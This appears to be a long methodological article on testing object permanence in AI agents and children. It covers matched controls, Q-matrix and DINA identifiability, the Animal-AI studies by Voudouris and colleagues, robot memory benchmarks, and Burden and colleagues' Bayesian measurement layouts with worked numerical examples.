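Positions, colours and other features that should be irrelevant also need to be balanced across tests and controls, because an agent may respond to them. One of the imaginary agents has object permanence but tends to go right. It passes 95% of instances with the reward on the right and 30% with the reward on the left. If the reward were on the right in every control and on the left in every test, the agent would pass 95% of the controls and 30% of the tests, and would seem to lack object permanence. If the reward were on each side equally often in both sets, the agent would pass 62.5% of each. Another imaginary agent passes 95% of instances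 in general, but only 10% when the wall hiding the reward is bright green. If every wall in the tests were bright green, this agent too would seem to lack object permanence.

Researchers can miss such a feature even when they choose their controls carefully. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In one episode a "helper" pushed it up, and in another a "hinderer" pushed it down. Infants then usually reached for the helper, and control experiments suggested that they did not simply prefer upward movement. In 2012, however, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced only in the helper's episode, when it reached the top. When they moved the bounce to the hinderer's episode, infants preferred the hinderer, and when they put it in both episodes, the preference disappeared.

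J. K. Hamlin, the first author of the 2007 study, responded in 2015 with experiments suggesting that Scarf's version had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. A replication in 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper. The original design could not separate the effect of the bounce from the effect of helping, though the bounce may not explain all of the original result.

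### The skill matrix

Educational testers describe the same problem mathematically. A student who subtracts fractions incorrectly may lack any of several skills. Testers use a grid called a Q-matrix, with a row for each question and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the question requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. The matrix below covers four of the Animal-AI tasks. "Steering" stands for everything that all the tasks require, including approaching rewards. The matrix omits memory and the inference needed after a blackout.

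| Task | Steering | Ramps | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in view, flat floor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic ramp task | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chick test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cup test | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013), in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, analyse a widely used model called DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a student needs every skill a question requires, so the skills are non-compensatory: being very good at one cannot make up for lacking another. Let αₖ be 1 if the student has skill k and 0 otherwise, and let qⱼₖ be the matrix entry for question j and skill k. The model first calculates

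ξⱼ = the product, over all skills k, of αₖ raised to the power qⱼₖ.

A skill that the question does not require contributes a factor of 1, whether or not the student has it. A required skill contributes 1 if the student has it and 0 if not. So ξⱼ is 1 if the student has every required skill and 0 otherwise.

The model then allows for luck. The slip rate sⱼ is the probability that a student with every required skill still gets the question wrong. The guess rate gⱼ is the probability that a student who lacks at least one of them gets it right. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

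P(correct) = 1 − sⱼ if ξⱼ = 1, and gⱼ if ξⱼ = 0.

In the earlier calculation with luck and slips, s was 0.1, and g was 0.3 for an agent that lacked only object permanence. DINA treats each skill as either present or absent. This is cruder than the graded capabilities in a measurement layout, but it makes it easy to see what a set of tasks can distinguish.

Zhang and colleagues show that a test can distinguish two skill profiles exactly when they would produce different results on at least one question without luck. They exclude questions for which 1 − s equals g, because students with and without the skills would do equally well on them. Luck affects how many instances an evaluator needs, but not which profiles the test can separate. A designer can therefore check a battery before anyone takes it by listing every possible profile and grouping those that would produce the same results without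 luck. For the four tasks above, the eight profiles form five groups.

| Profile | Flat floor | Ramp | Chick test | Cup test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, with or without the other two (4 profiles) | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Steering only | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Steering and ramps | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Steering and object permanence | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| All three | pass | pass | pass | pass |

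These tasks can establish whether an agent that can steer has object permanence. If an agent cannot steer, its results provide no evidence about the other two skills.

### When no task tests the target alone

A Q-matrix that can distinguish every profile is called complete, a term from *Cluster Analysis for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Chiu, Douglas and Li, 2009). In the DINA model, a matrix is complete only if, for each skill, at least one question requires only that skill. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers knew of this requirement well before 2009.

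Only a question that requires skill k alone can distinguish a student who has just that skill from one who has no skills. Every other question requires either a skill that both students lack or no skill at all, so their results on it differ only by luck. If each skill has a question that requires it alone, the answers show which skills a student has.

*The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) adds that, even with a complete matrix, each skill must appear in at least three questions for the data to determine the model's unknown quantities, such as the slip and guess rates.

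No Animal-AI task can test object permanence alone, because an agent must at least see the reward disappear and then move towards it. Infants don't have to move when researchers measure where they look, but they still have to see. *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) recommends a complete matrix, in which each capability has a task that requires only that capability, unless additional information is available. An evaluator of artificial agents can get this information by first testing supporting capabilities such as sight and movement, and then judge object permanence only in the agents that have them.

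It also helps to pair the target with different supporting skills. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, one question requires only skill 1, another requires skills 1 and 2, and a third requires skills 2 and 3. The first two questions cannot test skill 2 in a student who lacks skill 1, but the third can if the student has skill 3. The chick test likewise tests the target in an agent that can steer but cannot use ramps.

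Some agents will still be impossible to classify, and forcing a classification can produce strange results. In a well-known fraction-subtraction dataset, the DINA model often classified students who had answered every question wrong as having most of the skills. Zhang and colleagues explain that this can happen either because the model is wrong or because the test cannot separate the possible profiles. When the test cannot separate them, the classification depends entirely on the model's assumptions about how common each profile is. It would be more honest to report every profile that fits, so a report on an agent that never moves should leave object permanence undecided.

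The matrix also helps detect shortcuts, even though it has no column for them. The last-seen agent passes every task except the chick test, and the largest-wall agent passes every task except the cup test. Neither pattern appears among the five groups. According to the matrix, the cup test requires every skill that the chick test does, plus ramps, so no combination of these skills would let an agent pass the cup test and fail the chick test. If an agent does so over many instances, luck is unlikely to explain it, and the matrix is probably missing something.

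An agent that has object permanence but cannot work out where the reward went during a blackout would also pass the cup test and fail the chick test. Its route may help distinguish it from an agent that simply goes to where it last saw the reward. The last-seen agent should head for the middle of the arena, while an agent that knows the reward still exists might go on to search behind the walls.

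### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists use contrasting failures in a similar way to study the effects of brain damage. If a patient fails one task and passes another, the failed task may simply be harder. But if a second patient shows the opposite pattern, difficulty alone cannot explain both results. This pair of results is called a double dissociation. For example, a patient known as H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could not form lasting new memories of events. Another patient, K.F., could reliably repeat only one or two digits but had largely normal long-term learning. Together, these cases suggest that short-term and long-term memory depend on at least partly different systems.

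In the table of five agents, the agent that approaches only visible rewards passes the basic ramp task but fails the chick test, and the agent that cannot use ramps does the reverse, so neither task is simply a harder version of the other. An agent that passes a control but fails the matching test shows only a single dissociation, and it may have failed because the test is harder for some general reason, such as taking longer.

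However, a double dissociation does not show what the tasks measure. The last-seen agent passes the cup test and fails the chick test, and the largest-wall agent does the opposite, but neither has object permanence.

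## What did such a battery show about trained agents and children?

Voudouris and colleagues gave their cup, grid and chick tasks to ten trained agents and to 30 children aged four to seven. They expected the children to do well on everything, and the agents to pass the basic tasks and controls but fail the tests because they lacked object permanence. The children did roughly as expected. The agents failed the tests, but most also failed many of the controls, which makes their test failures much harder to interpret.

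Five of the agents learned by Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a method that directly adjusts an agent's behaviour so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The other five used Dreamer-v3, which also learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what will happen next. Both were among the leading methods in early 2023, when the children took part, so the results don't describe agents of late 2026. PPO 1 and Dreamer 1 trained only on the basic tasks. Agents 2 to 5 of each kind also trained on some or all of the controls. Agents 4 and 5 trained on 300 of the test tasks as well.

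For comparison, Voudouris and colleagues also ran several agents that move at random and the rule-following agent that approaches only rewards it can see. All the agents attempted 4,202 tasks. The children didn't have time for that many, so they played a selection of 51 (though the tasks described in the procedure add up to 49). They used a controller to find a farmer's apples while avoiding lava. They started with a tutorial of 11 basic and control tasks, which they could repeat as often as they liked, and then played 38 tests.

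The table gives the percentage of instances passed, for the children, the two comparison agents and four of the ten trained agents.

| | Basic | Cup control | Cup test | Grid control | Grid test | Chick control | Chick test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Rule-following agent | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Random agents | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
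| Dreamer 1 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| PPO 1 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

### Children and the rule-following agent

Hiding the reward made almost no difference to the children on the grid and chick tasks. They passed 69% of the grid tests and 68% of the chick tests, more than guessing can explain. A player who steers as well as in the control, but has to guess where the reward went, should pass at roughly the control rate divided by the number of hiding places. For the children, that would be at most 18% of the grid tests (with four holes) and about 35% of the chick tests (with two sides).

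Children develop object permanence long before age four, so these results mainly serve to check the battery, by showing that someone who has the capability can pass the tests. The children still failed about three tests in ten. Older children did better overall, with success rates of 68% at age four and 86% at age seven, though only three of the children were seven. Since even the youngest children already had object permanence, the improvement with age probably reflects something else, such as skill with the controller.

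Voudouris and colleagues built the rule-following agent without any memory for hidden objects, so it provides the opposite check. It passed 42% of the cup controls but 11% of the cup tests, and 58% of the grid controls but 4% of the grid tests. One would expect these drops in an agent that can get around but lacks object permanence.

On the chick tasks, however, it passed 49% of the tests, probably because its rules send it around any wall in its way, and once it is past the right wall, it can see the reward. With only one or two walls in the arena, that will often work.

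The random agents passed 3% of the chick tests, so an agent without object permanence can easily beat them. Dreamer 1, 3 and 4 all beat them by a statistically significant margin, but the best of the three, Dreamer 4, passed only about half as many tests as the rule-following agent. Voudouris and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they count a result as robust evidence of object permanence only if the agent outperforms both the random agents and the rule-following one.

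### The trained agents

Dreamer 3's result on the grid tasks is the most informative for a trained agent. It passed 70% of the controls, about as many as the children, but only 6% of the tests. It could evidently see the reward, come down the ramp and drop into the right hole when the reward stayed visible. If it had guessed among the holes in the tests, it would have passed between 6% (with 12 holes) and 18% (with four).

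Dreamer 3 had trained on all the controls and none of the tests, so it might have done better on the controls just because they were familiar. Dreamer 1 had trained on neither, and it passed 44% of the grid controls and 4% of the tests. PPO 1, with the same training as Dreamer 1, passed 28% of the grid controls and none of the tests. Familiarity with the controls can't explain either agent's lower score on the tests. These agents may still have registered that the reward was in a hole and then forgotten which one, but by Voudouris and colleagues' definition that would also be a lack of object permanence.

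Dreamer 3 did even worse on the cup tasks, failing every test and 99% of the controls, where the reward stayed in view. Whatever made it fail the controls would have been enough to make it fail the tests, so we can't tell from these results whether it has object permanence. The same is true of the other trained agents, none of which passed more than 6.5% of the cup controls, about half the random agents' rate. Since most of the test instances are cup tests, more than four fifths of the trained agents' test results are uninformative about object permanence.

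On the chick tasks, Dreamer 3 passed 41% of the controls and 21% of the tests. Choosing a side at random would have scored about 20%, so these results give no evidence that it tracked where the reward had gone.

Dreamer 4's results are harder to interpret. It passed 27% of the chick controls and 25% of the tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. This resembles the children's pattern, but at much lower pass rates. However, Dreamer 4 had trained on some of the 126 chick tests, because its 300 training tests were a random sample balanced by task type. If the sample was proportional to the size of each type, it included about 21 chick tests. If it drew equally from the three types, it included 100. Dreamer 4 may therefore have learned how to handle particular layouts. The rule-following agent also passed 49% of these tests without object permanence, so a 25% pass rate is weak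 evidence that Dreamer 4 has it.

The grid tests are not convincing evidence that Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 have object permanence, even though both agents beat the two kinds of comparison agent, which is all the rule literally requires. Each passed 11 of the 192 instances, or 5.7%, compared with 3.3% for the random agents and 3.9% for the rule-following agent. The advantage over the random agents was only marginally significant, and the study made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number. A 5.7% pass rate is also no better than guessing for an agent that can steer as well as Dreamer 3.

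### Why did the children do worse on a control?

The children passed 61% of the cup tests but only 47% of the cup controls, which should have been easier. The difference was not statistically significant, probably because there was so little control data. The children played ten cup tests but just one cup control. The published figure of 47.22% matches 17 passes in 36 attempts. If those were the counts and the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

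There could also be a real difference between the control and the cup tests. The control was part of the tutorial, so the children played it while they were still learning to steer, and they had more practice by the time they reached the cup tests. The one control instance they played may have been unusually hard, or its transparent walls may have confused them. Voudouris and colleagues don't investigate these possibilities. One way to do so would be to mix several cup controls in with the tests, so that children met both at the same stage of practice.

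The order matters for the other tasks too. The grid and chick controls were also in the tutorial, so the children's 71% pass rates on them may underestimate how well they could steer by the time they took the tests. With equal practice, they might have done somewhat better on the controls than on the tests. But this probably doesn't explain the whole result, because their test scores are far above guessing.

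### Why did more training make agents worse?

All ten agents trained on the full set of basic tasks. The agents that trained only on these tasks did well on them, but those that also trained on other tasks did badly.

| Agents | Training in addition to the basic tasks | Steps (millions) | Dreamer, basic tasks passed | PPO, basic tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 300 controls | 4 | 9% | 35% |
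| 3 | All controls | 8 | 18% | 37% |
| 4 | 300 controls, 300 tests | 6 | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | All controls, 300 tests | 10 | 10% | 5% |

The random agents passed 34% of the basic tasks. Six of the eight agents with extra training did much worse, even though they had practised the tasks. An agent that moves at random will sometimes reach a reward by chance, so an agent that scores 5% is probably repeating an unhelpful behaviour, such as standing still or turning in circles.

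Voudouris and colleagues report the drop without explaining it. Spreading practice over too many tasks doesn't explain it well. Dreamer 2 had twice as many training steps as Dreamer 1 for a little over twice as many tasks, so it had only about a tenth less practice per task, but it scored 9% on the basic tasks, compared with 80% for Dreamer 1.

Another possible explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. Each extra batch of tasks adds 2 million steps, which would fit a curriculum with separate stages. If the agents stopped seeing the basic tasks after the first stage, they could have forgotten them. But forgetting should leave an agent good at whatever it practised last, and several of these agents did poorly on everything. PPO 2, for example, failed every grid and chick task, including the controls. Dreamer 5 had the longest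 and most varied training of any Dreamer agent but passed under 2% of all its tasks.

Some training runs may simply have gone wrong. Reinforcement learning is notoriously unstable, and Voudouris and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind on each curriculum, so bad luck in a single run could look like an effect of the curriculum. The training was also fairly short compared with that of the 2019 Animal-AI competition winner, which also used a version of PPO and trained for 70 million steps. Repeating each run several times would show whether the curriculum matters. The agents' paths, which the researchers recorded but left out of their short paper, might show what the agents were doing instead of collecting the reward.

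Dreamer 3 failed 82% of the basic tasks but passed 70% of the grid controls, which require many of the same abilities. That combination should be rare in an agent with a general ability to see rewards and steer towards them, so Dreamer 3's skills seem to have been tied to particular layouts. When an agent's skills are tied to layouts, failing a basic task doesn't show that it will lack the corresponding skill in a test, and the matched control is a better guide to whether it has that skill.

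### How far the conclusions reach

Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed evidence of robust object permanence, a careful claim that the data support. They also make a stronger claim, because it is about what the agents lack. They write that recent advances in reinforcement learning have not yet given agents object permanence, at least under the settings and training the researchers chose.

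For some agents, the grid tasks support the stronger claim that they lack object permanence. Dreamer 1, 2 and 3 and PPO 1 and 3 each passed at least 28% of the grid controls but no more than 6% of the tests. On the chick tasks, Dreamer 2, Dreamer 3 and PPO 3 did significantly worse on the tests than on the controls, which adds some support to the claim. PPO 2, PPO 4, PPO 5 and Dreamer 5 failed nearly everything, so it is unclear whether they have object permanence.

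### An earlier comparison without controls

Comparison with an earlier study by some of the same researchers makes the value of the controls clearer. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 agents from the 2019 competition. Each child and agent attempted 40 tasks, four at each of ten levels, one of which tested object permanence and working memory. Children and agents did about equally well on the first two levels, which involved fetching visible food and making simple choices, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. The researchers took this to show that "AIs lack several cognitive abilities that children aged 6–10 possess".

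Four tasks without matched controls can't show that the agents lack object permanence. None of the agents reached the average pass mark on the third level either, where they had to get over or around obstacles, so their trouble with hidden rewards may have come from difficulty with walls and ramps.

In one object permanence task, the reward dropped into a hole, and Trrrrr, the agent that had won the competition, circled on a large ramp instead of searching. Its developers had rewarded it during training for gaining height so that it would seek out ramps. It may have failed because this training made it favor ramps too strongly. In another task, a reward rolled out of a red zone and behind a wall. The agent ironbar succeeded, while the average child did poorly. If failing a task always meant lacking the ability it tests, the average child would lack object permanence.

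Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They didn't know how the developers had trained the agents, and their scoring could not distinguish a slow, careful search from fast, nearly random movement. The children played online at home, where nobody could check whether they had help, and they got twice as long as the agents for each task. Differences among the children were related to how often they played joystick-controlled video games, but not to their age. This suggests the game itself imposed a demand that had little to do with the capabilities under test.

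*Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the two groups had enormously different experience. A child has spent years pushing real objects into one another, whereas the agents knew only a small virtual world with very few types of object. This objection also applies to the 2024 study. Controls can show that an agent fails when the reward goes out of sight, but not whether it would still fail if it had as much experience with hidden objects as a child.

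### Later tests

More recent work tests robot arms instead of agents in arenas. In *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025), Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues built 32 simulated tasks in which a robot has to remember something. In one group of tasks, the robot sees a ball in one of three positions, mugs then cover all three, and the robot must touch, push or lift the mug with the ball under it.

The first agent was trained with PPO and received complete information about the scene, including whatever it would otherwise have had to remember. It learned to solve all 32 tasks every time. This control shows that the arm can make the necessary movements and that PPO can learn them. But it removes the need for both vision and memory, so an agent that fails with camera images could be failing at either.

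In a second comparison, Cherepanov and colleagues trained two PPO agents, one with a memory network and one without, on a task where a coloured cube disappears and the robot must pick it out from several cubes. With three colours to choose from, the agent with memory did better. Both agents had the same camera images and arm, so the difference points to memory. With five or nine colours, both scored close to zero, and the cause is unclear. Both also failed the three-colour version when they were rewarded only for finishing the task, instead of getting continuous feedback on their progress. An agent with enough memory for the task can therefore still fail because of how it was trained.

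A missing control makes one result much harder to interpret. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five general-purpose robot control models trained on a shared set of robot data. Two upside-down mugs hang above a surface with a ball under one of them. The mugs then drop, hiding the ball, and the robot has to lift the correct mug. Across 1,000 scenes, no model succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. Guru and colleagues attribute this to the models' inability to use earlier observations.

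That can't be the whole explanation, because a robot with no memory would still pick the right mug about half the time if it could lift mugs. These robots must hardly ever have lifted either mug. The same models also struggled to pick up a target among clutter, where the best of them succeeded 18% of the time, so grasping may well be the problem. One could test this by repeating the task with transparent mugs. If the robots still failed, their scores on the original version would not be evidence about object permanence, just as Dreamer 3's scores on the cup tests are not.

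Researchers can avoid the problem of movement by examining a model's predictions, much as Baillargeon measured how long infants looked instead of asking them to reach. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) did this with V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video and can serve as the predictive part of a robot's planning system. After an object went out of sight, the model had to fill in the hidden region, and the experimenters checked whether its prediction was closer to a scene with the object or one without it. In one version of the model, the score for the object still being there was 0.92 in the first step after it disappeared, where 0.5 would be chance, and 0.00 in the next step, about a quarter of a second later. The model's video encoder detected the object perfectly, so poor vision does not explain the drop.

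## How is a capability profile computed from successes and failures?

Comparing pass rates, such as Dreamer 3's 70% on the grid controls and 6% on the grid tests, uses only part of the information in a battery. Within each group of tasks, rewards differ in distance, size and whether they lie beyond lava, and an agent's results may depend on all of these demands at once. A measurement layout takes them all into account, using a formula for the probability of passing to estimate the agent's capabilities from the known demands and results.

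Burden and colleagues built two layouts. One has two capabilities, navigation and vision, and they used it to analyse the 68 competition agents. The other has seven, including object permanence.

### From demands to a probability

The evaluator begins by recording the demands of every instance. The two-capability layout uses four facts about the reward:

- its distance from the agent's starting point, from 0 to 5.3
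- a size term from 0 to 1.9, which is higher for smaller rewards because they are harder to see
- whether it starts in front of the agent (0), to one side (0.5) or behind it (1)
- whether it is to the left (−1), in the centre (0) or to the right (1)

The agent has four unknown quantities. Its navigation capability is on the same scale as distance, and its vision capability is on the same scale as the size term. The agent may also have a bias, a tendency that affects its results although the task does not call for it. In this layout, the bias is a preference for moving right (positive) or left (negative). Noise, a number from 0 to 1, covers whatever the other three cannot explain.

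Subtracting a demand from the matching capability gives a margin. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the margin into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. For the two capabilities, the formulas are:

navigation performance = σ(navigation − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

vision performance = σ(vision − size term)

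A reward behind the agent therefore counts as 1.5 times as far away. "Side" is −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right, so a bias to the right helps with rewards on the right and hurts with rewards on the left.

An agent needs both capabilities to reach the reward (they are non-compensatory), so the layout multiplies the two probabilities. An agent with 0.9 for navigation and 0.1 for vision has a 0.09 probability of success, whereas averaging would give 0.5. An agent whose capabilities equal both demands gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. For tasks where one capability can make up for another, Burden and colleagues would add instead of multiplying.

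The final step mixes in the noise:

P(pass) = (1 − noise) × navigation performance × vision performance + noise × (1 − average success)

Average success is the share of all instances that the agent passed. The noise term is odd because it pulls each prediction towards the opposite of the agent's usual result. For an agent that passes 99% of instances, it pulls the prediction towards 0.01. Burden and colleagues do not explain this choice.

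### A worked example

An entrant called Juohmaru passed 54% of the instances. Its estimated navigation was 2.5, its vision 0.92 and its noise 0.26. The table applies the formulas to two rewards with a size term of 0.5. Both rewards are in the centre, so the bias has no effect.

| | In front, distance 1 | Behind, distance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation margin | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 2.5 − 4 × 1.5 = −3.5 |
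| Navigation performance | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Vision margin | 0.92 − 0.5 = 0.42 | 0.92 − 0.5 = 0.42 |
| Vision performance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Probability of passing, with noise | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Almost all of the 0.13 comes from the noise term, which adds 0.26 × 0.46 = 0.12 to both predictions. Without it, Juohmaru's predicted chance of reaching the distant reward would be close to zero.

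These numbers only illustrate the method, because the printed formulas cannot be exactly the ones that produced the published results. Under the printed formulas, vision performance is at most σ(1.9) = 0.87, even with the highest possible vision and the largest possible reward. No agent should therefore pass more than about 87% of instances, but five entrants passed 99% of them.

The formulas seem to lack a slope, a number that multiplies the margin before it enters the logistic function. In *Generalized Measurement Models*, Templin describes the slope as the change in the log-odds of success for each one-unit rise in ability. With a slope of 5, an agent with the highest vision would see the largest reward more than 99.9% of the time. Without a slope, the choice of units decides how sharply success falls off. If the vision scale ran to 19 instead of 1.9, the same formula would be ten times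 as steep. Burden and colleagues presumably scaled the margins in their analysis but did not print how.

### From results back to capabilities

To infer a capability profile from an agent's results, the evaluator uses Bayes' rule, as in the calculation for the three-wall task. Before seeing any results, Burden and colleagues treat every level of navigation, vision and noise as equally likely, and assume that the bias is probably small. They then ask how probable the agent's actual results would be under each possible profile. Profiles that make those results more probable become more likely.

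For example, suppose an agent has attempted four instances and the evaluator is considering two profiles. Profile A is Juohmaru's. Profile B has the same noise and average success, but better navigation (5) and worse vision (0.2). All four rewards are in the centre.

| Instance | Result | Chance of passing, profile A | Chance of passing, profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front, distance 1, medium reward (0.5) | pass | 0.48 | 0.43 |
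| Behind, distance 4, medium reward (0.5) | fail | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| In front, distance 4, largest reward (0) | fail | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| In front, distance 0.5, smallest reward (1.9) | pass | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Under profile A, the probability of these four results is 0.48 × 0.87 × 0.78 × 0.30, or about 0.098. Under profile B, it is about 0.046. If the two profiles were equally likely before the test, A is now about twice as likely as B. The last two instances contribute most of the difference, because each combines an easy demand on one capability with a hard demand on the other.

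A real analysis has to consider infinitely many combinations of the four unknown quantities, so Burden and colleagues used a sampling method, the No-U-Turn Sampler, in the statistics program PyMC. The sampler moves from one possible profile to another and, over a long run, visits the more likely profiles more often. For each agent, they ran it twice, discarded the first 1,000 profiles of each run and kept the next 1,000. The average of the kept profiles is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

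The sampler calculates how the probability would change if each capability were slightly higher or lower, so the formulas must be smooth. This is one reason to multiply probabilities instead of using a strict "and", as the DINA model does.

### Why not use the standard methods for people?

Psychologists usually estimate abilities from the results of many people. In factor analysis, they look for tests whose scores rise and fall together across people. If people with large vocabularies also tend to read well, a single underlying ability might explain both. Factor analysis requires many test-takers because one person's results cannot show which scores vary together.

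Item response theory is closer to a measurement layout. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In a textbook chapter on AI measurement, the Stanford AIMS Lab describes each question by its difficulty, its discrimination (the slope) and a guessing rate. One common formula is:

P(correct) = guessing + (1 − guessing) × σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

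Here, by contrast, the difficulty of each question is unknown. If a single agent fails a question, the question may be hard or the agent may be weak, and only other test-takers' results can show which. Burden and colleagues point out that the estimates are also relative to the group, so adding new systems can change the estimated ability of an old one. This is a particular problem in AI, where the group changes constantly.

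The factors from such an analysis also need interpreting. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a statistical model of AI systems' abilities that produced four axes, labelled Fluid Intelligence, Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities, and Legacy QA. The last sounds more like a collection of old question-answering benchmarks than an ability. Four of the ten runs reached a different solution, which shifted, by months or years, the dates when AI would overtake various groups of people.

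In a measurement layout, the demands are properties of the tasks, such as the distance to a reward, and are the same for every agent. Burden and colleagues could therefore estimate each agent's profile without using the results of the other 67. Written questions have no obvious equivalent of distance, but evaluators can rate their demands with a rubric, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) did for existing benchmarks.

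This method does not need a group of agents, but the single agent must attempt many varied instances, and someone has to decide in advance which features matter and how the capabilities combine. The profile also depends partly on the choice of instances, because the noise term contains the agent's average success, which would fall if the evaluator removed the easy instances.

### How much did 69 instances reveal?

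For competition agents with middling scores, the estimated profiles predicted held-out results better than the average score did. Burden and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

The estimates of individual capabilities remained quite uncertain. If every navigation level from 0 to 5.3 is equally likely, the standard deviation is 1.53. After 69 results, the standard deviation was still 1.08 for Juohmaru and 1.26 for daydayup, the entrant with stronger navigation than vision. For vision, it fell from 0.55 to 0.44 for Juohmaru and 0.46 for daydayup. Many of an agent's failures could be due to either capability, so a profile with better navigation and worse vision may fit the results almost as well.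 This uncertainty matters less for prediction, because profiles that fit equally well often lead to similar predictions.

The estimates of bias were even less certain. Two entrants, Thursday and MadStorks, passed similar shares of instances (30% and 28%), although Thursday had the higher estimated navigation ability (0.71, compared with 0.39). Burden and colleagues explain this by Thursday's stronger bias to the right, which would hurt it when the reward was on the left. Thursday's estimated bias was 1.14, compared with 0.19 for MadStorks, but the standard deviations were 0.76 and 0.79, down from 1 before the researchers saw any results. The explanation may be right, but these data do little to support it.

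The noise estimate is also of limited use, because it barely distinguished an entrant that fit the layout's assumptions from one that didn't. Juohmaru did worse as rewards became smaller and farther away, as the layout assumes, but sparklemotion did not follow this pattern. Sparklemotion's estimated noise was 0.31, only slightly higher than Juohmaru's 0.26, and both estimates had large uncertainties.

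### Adding object permanence

The second layout has capabilities for object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, ramps, lava and platforms, as well as a left-right bias and noise. For ramps, lava and platforms, the evaluator records only whether an instance contains them. The corresponding capability is the agent's probability of coping with the obstacle:

ramp performance = 1 − (1 − ramp capability) × ramp present

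If there is no ramp, this factor equals 1 and does not change the product. If there is a ramp, it equals the ramp capability. The formulas for lava and platforms work the same way.

Memory and object permanence matter only when something hides the reward:

memory performance = σ(memory − seconds hidden)

object permanence performance = memory performance × σ(object permanence − seconds hidden × other possible places)

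For example, when a reward disappears behind one of three walls for two seconds, it could be in two other places, so the demand on object permanence is 2 (seconds) × 2 (other places) = 4. With twelve holes in the floor, it is 2 × 11 = 22. An agent with an object permanence level of 10 would easily meet the first demand but almost never meet the second. When nothing hides the reward, Burden and colleagues set object permanence performance to 1. A control task with the reward in view therefore provides information about navigation and vision without affecting the estimate of object permanence.

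The formulas above follow the description in the paper's main text. The formula in the appendix does not match that description and would make success less likely as object permanence increased, so it is probably a misprint.

The layout calculates the probability of passing by multiplying together performance on object permanence, vision and the four kinds of navigation, then mixing in the noise as before.

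This treats object permanence as a matter of degree, although Burden and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists usually discuss it as present or absent. An agent that knows hidden objects still exist but confuses similar holes would get a low score. A longer delay also raises the demands on both memory and object permanence, which makes the two hard to separate.

### A blind test with synthetic agents

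Nobody knows the true capabilities of the competition agents, so their profiles cannot be checked directly. Burden and colleagues therefore split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on 2,188 instances from O-PIAAGETS. The other built the object permanence layout and tried to work out what each agent was like, without knowing how the first team had designed the agents.

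Some agents were simple reference cases, such as an agent that passes everything. Others had object permanence and one specific weakness. A third group could find hidden rewards only in certain types of task, and two agents used a shortcut strategy. The table compares the designs of four agents with their inferred profiles.

| Design | Inferred profile |
|---|---|
| Passes 95% of instances without lava and 10% of those with it | Lava capability 0.08; ramps 1.00, platforms 0.99 |
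| Passes 95% of instances without ramps and 10% of those with them | Ramp capability 0.14 |
| Has poor vision, and passes half of instances when the reward's size is 1.5 | Vision 3.6, which means an even chance of seeing a reward of size 1.4 |
| Passes every instance with probability 0.5 | Noise 0.98; lava and ramp capabilities about 0.5, almost as uncertain as before the test |

Because capabilities and demands are on the same scale, the estimate of 3.6 for poor vision translates directly into a reward size, which is close to the one in the design. The last row is also encouraging, because the uncertainty stayed high when the results contained no information about lava or ramps, so the inference team could recognise that the agent was passing at random.

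The researchers themselves judged that the second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. The team did especially well with agents that had a single weakness. Most of the agents it got wrong used a shortcut or passed only certain types of task, and the layout did not record task types.

A second measure was the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents. That is fairly large, since answering 0.5 every time would have given an error of 0.29 if the true levels had been evenly spread across the scale. However, many of these agents were at the top of the scale, where 0.5 would have been a worse guess. For the 13 agents whose designs used only features in the layout, the error was 0.13.

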